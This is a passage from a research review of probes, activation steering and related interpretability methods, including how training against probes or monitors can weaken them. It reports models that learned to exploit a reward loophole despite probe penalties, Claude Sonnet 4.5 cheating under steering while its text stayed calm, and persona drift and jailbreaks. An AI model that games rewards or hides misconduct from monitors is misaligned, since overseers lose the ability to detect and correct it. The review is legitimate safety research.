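The researchers fitted new linear probes before and after training and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before training, the probes reached 0.88 for harmfulness on Mistral, 0.89 for harmfulness on Llama and 0.99 for dishonesty on Qwen. After training on refitted probes, new probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. Results were similar on texts from unrelated datasets.

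New probes detected harmfulness just as well after training on *fixed* probes. The change in behaviour therefore came from refitting the probes, and harmfulness stayed readable with or without refitting. A developer who trained on a fixed probe and then fitted a new one would have found that the training had failed.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the study's title suggests. The main test used answers from an existing dataset, so it shows that the trained model still represents harm in text that someone else wrote, but not that a probe would catch the model's own misconduct if it took a new form. The honesty results show this limitation. On the prompts that measured the improvement in honesty, new probes were already poor before training, at 0.73, and only slightly worse after it, at 0.69 to 0.72.

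### Ranking answers instead of adding a loss term

A probe can also guide training indirectly, by deciding which of several answers to prefer. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared the two approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, which had to reply to toxic online comments. In the direct approach, the model imitated toxic comments while training minimised

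L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text and p(h) is the probability of toxicity according to a fixed probe. In the indirect approach, the model wrote five replies to each comment, the probe scored them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest score to the one with the highest. As a baseline, a separate classifier ranked the replies by their text alone.

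| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks replies | 11% | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe ranks replies | 14% | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank replies | 15% | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no probe | 38% | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. DPO on replies ranked by the probe lowered this rate substantially and left toxicity easy for probes to detect. Adding the probe's score to the loss as a direct penalty barely offset the effect of imitating toxic text, with an apparent benefit of three fewer toxic replies in a hundred. The probe used in the loss became slightly less accurate (AUROC 0.942, compared with 0.974 when it played no part in training), but new probes worked as well as before. The main failure of direct training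 was therefore that it barely changed the behaviour, not that it destroyed the signal.

Giving the probes more weight did not reliably reduce toxicity. When Wehner and Fritz raised the weight λ from 1 to 1,000, toxicity went from 36% to 38% with ten probes averaged, and from 37% to 34% with the probes used in turn.

One suggested explanation is that DPO protects the signal because the model must keep distinguishing between replies that the probe scored differently. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored every reply before training began. With the rankings fixed, shifting the model's activations alone can't improve the objective unless it also changes what the model writes.

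The baseline result complicates any rule against training on probes. Training on text alone left toxicity harder for a probe to detect than training on probe rankings did. However, each result comes from one training run with noisy measurements. Wehner and Fritz also could not determine whether DPO on probe rankings had removed the toxic processing or had made the replies politer while leaving that processing intact and detectable. Probes would also be most useful for properties that, unlike toxicity, are not visible in the text.

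### Penalties during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so the activations a probe scores usually change during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks with a loophole and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe flagged an answer. In most runs, the model still learned to exploit the loophole. The probe's readings also shifted, although the probe affected the model only through the penalty and no gradient passed through it.

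Keeping gradients away from the probe is therefore not enough to explain DPO's success, because a model can still learn to shift its activations if doing so raises its reward. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the probe's readings did not shift, though some cheating remained. In a medical chat task, they combined this method with easier questions and a more sensitive threshold. Sycophantic answers fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2 points.

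A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its value during training. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% of the time, but made their mistakes at random, did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a real probe's mistakes because they follow a pattern, but it cannot learn to exploit random ones.

### Whether developers should train on internal signals

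The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train a model on a probe, and called doing so "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the core of his argument, which is that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method. Mowshowitz reasons that developers need the technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Byrnes also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

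The fixed-probe results and the shifting readings in reinforcement learning are direct evidence for this view. Written reasoning is a parallel case. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which penalising signs of cheating in a model's reasoning could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

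Byrnes accepts the argument for language models but not for every design. He believes that the human brain rewards people for thoughts about a friend's happiness, and so trains on its own internal states. He thinks this works because the reward changes what a person wants but does not directly change the beliefs that the reward system reads. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes later added that even a separated system would repeat an undetected deception if it found one by chance.

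Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the reinforcement learning study, made the opposite case in February 2026. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, he argues that all training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for outputs but forbidden for activations. He adds that internal signals might capture things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He also doubts that lie detectors are worth so much protection yet, because he does not trust any existing one. He defends research on the question but leaves open whether companies should use such methods on their most capable models.

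Probably the best reply came from a commenter on his post, who argued that someone who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and someone who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but training on the activations leaves nothing further back to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody else had already shown that it hides misconduct. Another reply was that internals can be measured in more than one way, so a different kind of probe might still work when one fails. The September study partly supports this, but its new probes were very similar to the ones in the objective. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) goes further by training with a probe and checking the gains with a separate measure of behaviour.

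Nanda also predicted that regularly retrained probes would be more effective than fixed ones but more dangerous, because training would then put pressure on whether probes could read the model at all. The September study found that retrained probes were more effective, as he expected. It found little of the danger, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers trained new probes at every step. But the harmfulness training lasted only 50 steps, and the study leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

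In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes using labelled parts of a model to predict what it will learn from each example, then intervening to change what it learns. A critic in a discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform* described the company's whole value proposition as measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement, and guessed that this would make interpretability harder overall. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, tentatively favours using such measures more in training, but grants that this also selects in part for misbehaviour that is harder to see.

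## Tests of limits on the scaling factor as a safety measure

If a large scaling factor damages a model, a developer might hope to make steering safe by limiting the factor. Researchers have set such limits by fixing a range in advance, finding the highest factor at which the text stays coherent, setting a maximum loss of predictive accuracy, or computing a separate limit for each prompt. Activation capping, a method from January 2026, instead restricts where an activation may lie, regardless of how far steering has to move it.

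### Fixed ranges and coherence limits

A fixed range, such as the −5 to 5 that Anthropic found for Claude 3 Sonnet, is simple to apply, but it may not carry over to another model or even another task on the same model. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested two earlier methods, PASTA and SpotLight, that make a model pay more attention to the user's instructions. In the test, Llama 3.1 8B had to solve school math problems and give each answer in a prescribed format.

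| Method and setting | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, recommended setting | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, retuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, recommended setting | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, retuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |

Both recommended settings made the formatting almost perfect but the mathematics much worse. After Kang and Kim retuned the settings on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, PASTA still lost 20 points on the math problems. They may have put PASTA at a disadvantage by preparing it with about 10 examples per task, when its inventors used up to 1,000.

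A limit on incoherent answers allows a different maximum scaling factor for each direction. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They wanted to compare features at their greatest effect on readable text, so the rule leaves no margin of safety. Their grader also counts satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, so the measure combines different faults. A developer who adopted the rule would need many samples, because if 4 of 44 answers were incoherent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

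*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a relative limit that required the steered model to keep at least 90% of the coherence score it achieved without steering under a well-behaved system prompt. Within that limit, the researchers chose the layer and coefficient that expressed the trait most strongly. Adding a fixed multiple of the vector at these settings still lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended replies. Coherence also declined over ten-turn conversations when they steered towards compassion in this way.

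### Budgets for lost predictive accuracy

Raj's procedure set a budget in points of benchmark accuracy. The formula that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for small factors suggests another kind of budget, in cross-entropy. If the increase may not exceed B, then

α ≤ √(2B / Var(M))

In the earlier example with "fine", "sad" and "despairing", the variance is 0.41. A budget of 0.01 allows a factor of about 0.22, which raises the combined probability of the two sad words from 10% to 15%. After the gloomier prompt, the variance is 1.29 and the same budget allows a factor of only 0.12. A developer who used 0.22 for both prompts would reach about three times the budget on the second. The formula assumes a perfectly trained model, so in practice someone would have to measure the loss.

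Kang and Kim tested limits that apply to every single token. At each step, their program computes the model's predictions with and without steering and rejects the steering if the two differ too much. Two of the limits used the KL divergence and a symmetric relative of it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The third looks only at the most likely token. It accepts the steered model's first choice z̃ if

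p(z̃) ≥ β · p(z*)

where p is the unsteered probability and z* the unsteered model's first choice. If z* has a probability of 0.6 and β is 0.5, steering may switch to another token only if that token already had a probability of at least 0.3.

On a fifth of IFEval, the unsteered model scored 72.6%. With the third test, the score reached 78.2% at β = 0.5, while the best scores with the other two were 74.3% and 74.8%. Kang and Kim suggest that the divergences add up changes over the whole vocabulary, including thousands of rare tokens, and so reject steering even when the most likely token is acceptable. The standard deviations over three runs were as high as 3 points, so the ranking of the two divergences is unreliable.

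### When the factor acts as a switch

Kang and Kim's own method shows that the scaling factor may not control the strength of steering at all. In a transformer, each token draws information from earlier tokens. The model scores each earlier token by comparing its key, a list of numbers, with the current token's query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Kang and Kim multiply the keys of the tokens in the user's instruction by a factor, which multiplies their scores by the same factor.

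Suppose one instruction token and one other token both score 1, so each gets a weight of 50%. A factor of 10 raises the first score to 10, and the softmax then gives the instruction token 99.99% of the weight, so a factor of 100 can add almost nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, performance was stable for factors from 10 to 100,000. The total shift in the model's internal representations levelled off almost at once as the factor grew, and Kang and Kim compare the factor to an on/off switch. The shift grew smoothly when they steered more layers.

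They therefore fixed the factor at 100 and varied the number of layers. At each token, the program first steers all 32 layers. If the steered choice fails the probability test, it drops the less influential half of the layers and tries again, until a choice passes or no layers are left. This raised the IFEval score from 77.5% to 81.8%. Steering any fixed number of layers throughout did worse. On the formatted math problems, 99.1% of answers had the correct format and 86.9% were correct, more than without steering. The model generated text about 16% more slowly.

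The switch-like behaviour comes from scaling keys before a softmax, so it does not carry over to adding a vector to the residual stream, where many experiments have found graded effects. Because of this behaviour, a developer should check whether changing the factor near the proposed limit has any effect. With Kang and Kim's method, a limit of 1,000 would have looked much stricter than one of 10,000 but made no difference.

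### Limits computed for each prompt

Since the best factor depends on the prompt, some methods compute the size of the push from the prompt's own activation. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, do this for models that accept images and video. They extract a refusal direction from text alone, then subtract the average activation for randomly coloured images, because images tend to push activations towards refusal whether or not they are harmful. If what remains, h, points away from refusal, the method does nothing. Otherwise it moves the activation along the refusal direction by

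r = min(‖h − μ_accept‖, ‖h − μ_refuse‖)

where the two averages μ come from requests that the model accepted and refused. D'Incà and colleagues call the region within this distance a trust region, on the grounds that steps inside it stay in territory that the data cover.

A constructed example in two dimensions shows when this rule works and when it fails. The average activation is (0, 0) for accepted requests and (10, 0) for refused ones, so refusal lies along the first axis. An activation at (4, 3) is 5 units from the nearer average, so steering moves it 5 units along that axis to (9, 3), close to the refused requests. An activation at (4, 20) resembles neither group and is about 20.4 units from the nearer average, so steering moves it to (24.4, 20), far beyond any refused request. The rule therefore allows more steering on less familiar inputs.

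The table shows results before and after steering. MMMU consists of college-level questions with pictures.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
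| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

In four models, the method increased refusals of unsafe images without lowering their MMMU scores. The fifth, Qwen3.5, lost 12.6 points on MMMU, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to modest over-refusal. Qwen3.5 refused safe images least often of the five models, so its refusals of safe images did not predict the drop.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, take the opposite approach and weaken steering on unfamiliar prompts. They score how well the examples used to build the steering cover a new prompt, and compare its score with those of reference prompts of the intended kind. They then multiply the steering by

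g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

Here r is the share of reference prompts that the examples cover better than they cover the new prompt, and p is a setting. With p = 0.9, steering has full strength up to r = 0.9, half strength at r = 0.95, and none at r = 1.

Dalili and colleagues built their steering from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the steering raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 43.0% to 68.1%, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed close to those of the unsteered model. A simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest examples, gave similar protection to three other steering methods. Across the four methods, this gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

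Exam questions and math problems look unlike TruthfulQA, so the gate probably switches off most of the steering, and these benchmark scores then come from a model that is hardly steered. On TruthfulQA, where the steering does act, the share of truthful answers rose from 45.1% to 82.8%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. The gate restricts side effects to the kind of prompt the developer intended to steer, but does not reduce them on those prompts.

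### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer in the character of a helpful assistant, but a user can draw them into another role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual character. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor and ghost. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the answers in which the model fully played the role. The axis is the average for the ordinary Assistant minus the average over the fully played roles, a difference vector like those in earlier experiments.

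Steering towards the Assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful role. Steering away from it led them to adopt new identities. For example, when told to act as an economist, Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose at extreme strengths.

Models also drift along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users described emotional problems or asked them about the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer lay on the axis. A check at the start of a conversation would therefore be of little use for predicting the model's position in later turns.

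Distance from the Assistant is only a rough sign of danger. Its correlation with harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues keep the model near its usual character with this edit:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant direction, which must have length 1. The projection, h·v, is how far the activation extends along v, and the threshold τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

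This "cap" is actually a floor, since it up-weights the Assistant direction when its activity is low and never turns it down. Replacing min with max would give a ceiling, which a developer needs to stop a concept from becoming too strong. The ceiling would leave 2 unchanged and lower 7 to 5. The table compares the floor and the ceiling with plain addition and with the two threshold methods from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. One of those methods moves any projection below the threshold to a fixed target, here 9, and the other reflects it across the threshold.

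| Rule | Starts at 2 | Starts at 4.9 | Starts at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ceiling at 5 | 2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Add 3 | 5 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Below 5, move to 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Below 5, reflect | 8 | 5.1 | 7 |

The floor and the reflection barely change an activation just below the threshold, whereas the fixed target moves it by more than 4 units. None of the three methods limits the size of the change. The floor would move a projection of −20 by 25 units, so the largest changes are to the activations furthest from ordinary Assistant text.

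To choose τ, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 912,000 projections from answers collected for the roles and the ordinary Assistant. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. They report that it lies close to the Assistant's average, which makes sense if the percentiles run from the most to the least Assistant-like answer. If they run the other way, the Assistant's average should be near the top.

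A floor at the Assistant's average would also intervene in about half of ordinary answers if they were spread evenly around that average. In its summary of the research, Anthropic calls capping a light-touch intervention that can leave most behaviour untouched. The edits to ordinary answers may well be small, but they are probably not rare.

Editing one layer was not enough. Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for each layer and tried blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They applied the floor at every token.

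The tests measured harm on 1,100 combinations of a harmful role and a harmful question. They measured abilities on 541 IFEval prompts, 1,400 questions from a harder version of MMLU, 1,000 GSM8K problems and 171 items from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected the floor might weaken such soft skills.

The best settings cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the four benchmarks, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut about 26% to 35% would still succeed. The researchers also compared settings by summing the changes on the four benchmarks, which can hide a loss on one of them. They chose the settings using the same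 tests that produced the 60% figure, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

They also replayed whole conversations with the floor in place. Without it, Qwen had told a user with increasingly grandiose ideas about AI consciousness, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," but with the floor it hedged. Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the floor it recognised signs of serious distress. With the floor, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it refused or redirected the illegal requests. These are selected cases with simulated users, and none of the three models is a frontier model or was trained to reason at length.

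### What can change inside a limit

Steering with the toxic persona feature misaligned GPT-4o within the 10% limit, which is the clearest evidence that a coherence limit does not protect a model's values. Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new samples before grading, so incoherence cannot explain the result. They also cite Turner and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent.

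Limits on the scaling factor based on benchmark scores can also miss changes in behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet's stated opinions shifted at factors between −5 and 5, a range that such a limit would allow. Reading the model's output would not catch every such change, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated under "desperate" steering while its writing stayed calm.

Steering can also change behaviour greatly in the intended direction. Applying the honesty direction from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* with the two threshold methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, respectively. In the game Among Us, where two impostors must deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% and 80%. A developer cannot judge from a coherence score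 whether such a large change is an improvement.

A limit on each token cannot ensure that steering is safe. Suppose an unsteered model has a 55% chance of starting its next sentence with a word that admits a mistake, and a 45% chance of starting with one that hides it. With β at 0.5, Kang and Kim's test accepts any first word with a probability above 27.5%, so steering may select the word that hides the mistake every time. Kang and Kim warn that their method strengthens instructions without checking whether they are ethical.

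Activation capping does better on this point, because Lu and colleagues chose τ by measuring conduct as well as ability. It could still shift traits that they did not measure. When they steered base models (those not yet trained as assistants) towards the Assistant end, the models less often described a spiritual or religious purpose, and Llama less often called itself creative, curious or open-minded. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved models away from the Assistant, so a novelist who asks for rough, ironic prose may trigger the floor. None of the four ability benchmarks tests fiction or stated opinions.

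### Several directions at once

A developer may want more honesty, more calm and more caution together, and separate limits do not add up to a joint one. This follows from the geometry and the formulas, since the experiments on limits described here steer one concept at a time. If two pushes each use up a cross-entropy budget, the approximation for small factors gives their joint cost as

2 · (1 + ρ) × the budget

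where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of log-odds. Two unrelated pushes cost twice the budget, and two that favour the same words cost four times as much. Related concepts are the likelier choice in practice. Wang and colleagues found that their ten misalignment features, especially those for sarcasm, were more similar to one another than random features are.

The effect of a floor on one direction's projection depends on the order of the edits. Suppose the projection onto the Assistant direction is 6, the floor is 5, and a developer also adds a calm vector of size 10 whose cosine with the Assistant direction is −0.3. If the program applies the floor first, the floor has no effect, and the calm vector then lowers the projection to 3. If it applies the floor last, the floor raises the projection from 3 to 5 but slightly weakens the calm edit.

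Enforcing one floor can also push another projection below its floor. Suppose two directions have a cosine of −0.5, both floors are at 5, and the projections are 2 and 5. Raising the first projection by 3 lowers the second to 3.5, and raising the second back to 5 then lowers the first to 4.25. The program would have to repeat the corrections or solve for both floors together. The developer would also have to test the combination, since directions that are harmless alone may cause harm together.

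### Limits in deployed models

The limits with published settings come from research. Lu and colleagues give the exact layers and percentile for capping two open-weight models, and Anthropic has a public research demonstration where visitors can chat with a standard model and a capped one. Neither source describes a limit on steering in a commercial product, and Lu and colleagues list putting capping into production as an open challenge.

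If a developer published a limit on the scaling factor, outsiders would learn little from it unless they also knew the steering direction, its length, the layers and tokens where it is applied, and the behavioural tests that the steered model passed at that setting.

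## What interpretability tools can confirm about an intervention

A developer who turns up a direction labelled "calm" and reports that the model is now calmer has made four claims:

1. Activity along the direction rises when the text involves calm.
2. The model uses the direction to produce its output.
3. Turning the direction up makes the model behave more calmly.
4. Nothing else important changes.

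Each of these claims needs its own test, because none follows from the ones above it. For example, a direction can track calm in the text without affecting what the model writes, or it can affect the writing in some way other than making it calmer. Researchers can check whether the direction responds to calm by testing it on new texts. To find out whether the model uses the direction, they have to change the activity along it and see whether the output changes accordingly. They have to measure the intended effect in the model's behaviour, at the strength the developer plans to use. The last claim is the hardest to test, because no list of possible side effects is complete.

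### Feature labels and what activates the features

The language model that labels an autoencoder feature can also test the label by using it to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A high score is evidence only that the feature responds to the labelled concept on texts like those tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change.

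*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested feature labels in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Some labels were accurate. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Turning the feature up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

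Other labels were misleading.

| Label | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Coffee | the letters "coff", including those in "coffin" |
| Morocco | the letters "mor", including those in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "exposure" in any sense, including the photographic one |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
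| Climate change and its impacts | over 96% of all tokens |

When the researchers turned the "coff" feature down and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This is the effect that the feature's activity would suggest, so only the label was wrong. A developer who trusted the label would have expected a change in how the model wrote about drinks.

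Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. For each of five features about coffee in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that suited its label, then compared all five features' activity on each set. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and steered the model differently.

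Ronge and colleagues chose these examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their results do not show what share of labels is wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if the method is meant for safety-critical uses. Their argument is reasonable, because a developer who turns up one feature depends on that feature's label, not on the average quality of labels.

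### Readable directions that the model does not use

A probe can predict a property accurately from activity that has no influence on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how the usual way of fitting a probe can produce this result. The paper studies probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. The simplest fitting method, ordinary least squares, chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. Ridge regression adds a regularisation term, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to discourage large weights.

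The activations can be split into perpendicular directions along which activity is uncorrelated. For each one, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between activity along the direction and the property, σ² is the variance of that activity, and n is the number of examples. Without regularisation, λ is 0 and the probe divides by the variance alone. If activity along a direction hardly varies, the variance is tiny, and even a coincidental covariance can give a large weight.

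A constructed case with 8,000 examples and a property of variance 1 shows the size of the problem. The second direction is unrelated to the property, and its covariance is typical of what chance alone would produce.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the property | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, almost constant | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

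The unregularised probe points mostly along the unrelated direction. The penalty lowers the useful weight by about a quarter and nearly eliminates the weight on the unrelated direction.

Emneby and colleagues then tested real probes on Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts that named a person and ended "was born in 19", and fitted probes for the birth year to the activations at the name. They then copied the activity along a probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the first person's. For comparison, they trained a reference direction on the results of such swaps, without regard to how well it predicted the birth year.

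| Direction | Variation in birth year explained | Typical error after the swap | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 93% | 3.7 decades | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 75% | 2.7 decades | 26° |
| Reference | 31% | 2.5 decades | 0° |

The percentages apply to the data used for fitting. Swapping activity along the unregularised probe's direction gave the same error as no swap, so the direction that best predicted the birth year had no useful effect on the output. Regularisation made the swaps more effective up to a point, but their effect weakened again as λ rose further.

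Researchers usually check for a bad probe by testing it on new data. This would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unregularised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed. But it would have missed the problem in a small transformer whose correct output can be calculated exactly, because the unregularised probe still predicted better than the ridge probe on new data, even though steering with the unregularised probe had almost no effect.

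Emneby and colleagues chose λ by looking at the swaps, so a developer who chooses it by predictive accuracy cannot expect the same benefit. Their evidence also comes from one large model and from probes that predict numbers, while most probes sort texts into classes. Still, the distinction applies to the refitted harmfulness probes. A new probe that detects harm shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it.

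The swaps used only values that occur naturally. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work in which unnatural values activated pathways that the network never normally used. If a feature in a steering experiment changes the output only at ten times its highest recorded activation, this shows that later layers respond to extreme values, not that they use the feature when processing ordinary text.

Another approach starts with parts that certainly belong to the model's computation, such as neurons. Many neurons in a transformer each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons both by what activates them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful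 text less well than trained classifiers. The best direction for steering towards a concept may therefore differ from the best one for detecting it.

### Reading steered text back through an autoencoder

Turning up a feature can have effects that even an accurate label doesn't predict. Ronge and colleagues steered with a feature for tennis and had the model complete "My favorite sport is". The answer changed from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. Steering with a feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6. These are single short completions, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The paper describes steering both as multiplying the existing activation and as multiplying the feature's vector, so its coefficients are hard to compare with those of other studies.

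Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure the effects of a vector more systematically. They add it to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and have the model write many short texts. They then run the finished texts back through the model and an autoencoder, and compare the average activation of every feature with its average on unsteered texts:

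y = average f(steered texts) − average f(unsteered texts)

Here f is the list of feature activations, so y has one entry for each of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. A large positive entry means steering made the corresponding kind of text more common.

The researchers repeated this for every feature, with 896 texts of 32 tokens each. In one hand-picked case, a feature active on months after a day, as in "1st of January", made the model write the digits of years. Another feature, active on "say", increased the activity of a feature for "hello". Both effects make sense, because years follow dates and greetings follow "say". A correct label for when these features were active would still have misled a developer about what they did.

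SAE-Targeted Steering turns the measurement into a method for building vectors. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the effects ŷ of any vector x. To increase feature j, they combine two directions:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first part is the direction that the formula associates with feature j. The constant b is the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every vector, so the second part steers away from changes that steering tends to cause in general. The last step rescales s to length 1.

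Vectors aimed at one feature, which Soo and colleagues later compared with their own, also did better on average than difference vectors and single features in the original tests. Those tests used the same combined score for behaviour and coherence. The largest gain was on London, where the older methods scored 0.05 or less and the new one scored 0.54. But at very high strengths, the steered model wrote only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. A developer who looked only at the increase in London text would have missed this loss of variety.

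Chalnev and colleagues took the measurements behind the formula with each vector set to the strength that raised cross-entropy by 0.5. This makes the model's predictions substantially worse, multiplying the probability of the actual next token by about 0.61 on average. The formula describes effects at roughly that strength, and its predictions may be wrong at other strengths because many effects rise and then fall as strength increases.

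The method can miss several kinds of side effect. It detects a change only if the autoencoder has a feature for it, and someone has to interpret the result. In the example of the months, the feature that changed most had no clear meaning and was active on 45% of tokens. Averaging also hides rare behaviour, because one alarming text among 896 contributes only about 0.1% of the average. The texts were open-ended continuations of prompts such as "Last night", so weaker refusals of harmful requests would not have appeared. Because the method analyses what the model wrote, it could easily miss a case like the composed cheating of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the reasoning looked normal and the problem was in the code.

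Chalnev and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two related base models, did not study safety-relevant tasks, and can target only concepts the autoencoder contains. Within those limits, their method is a first check that takes little effort, since it can reveal unexpected effects before a developer has thought of a benchmark for them.

### Making features more nearly perpendicular

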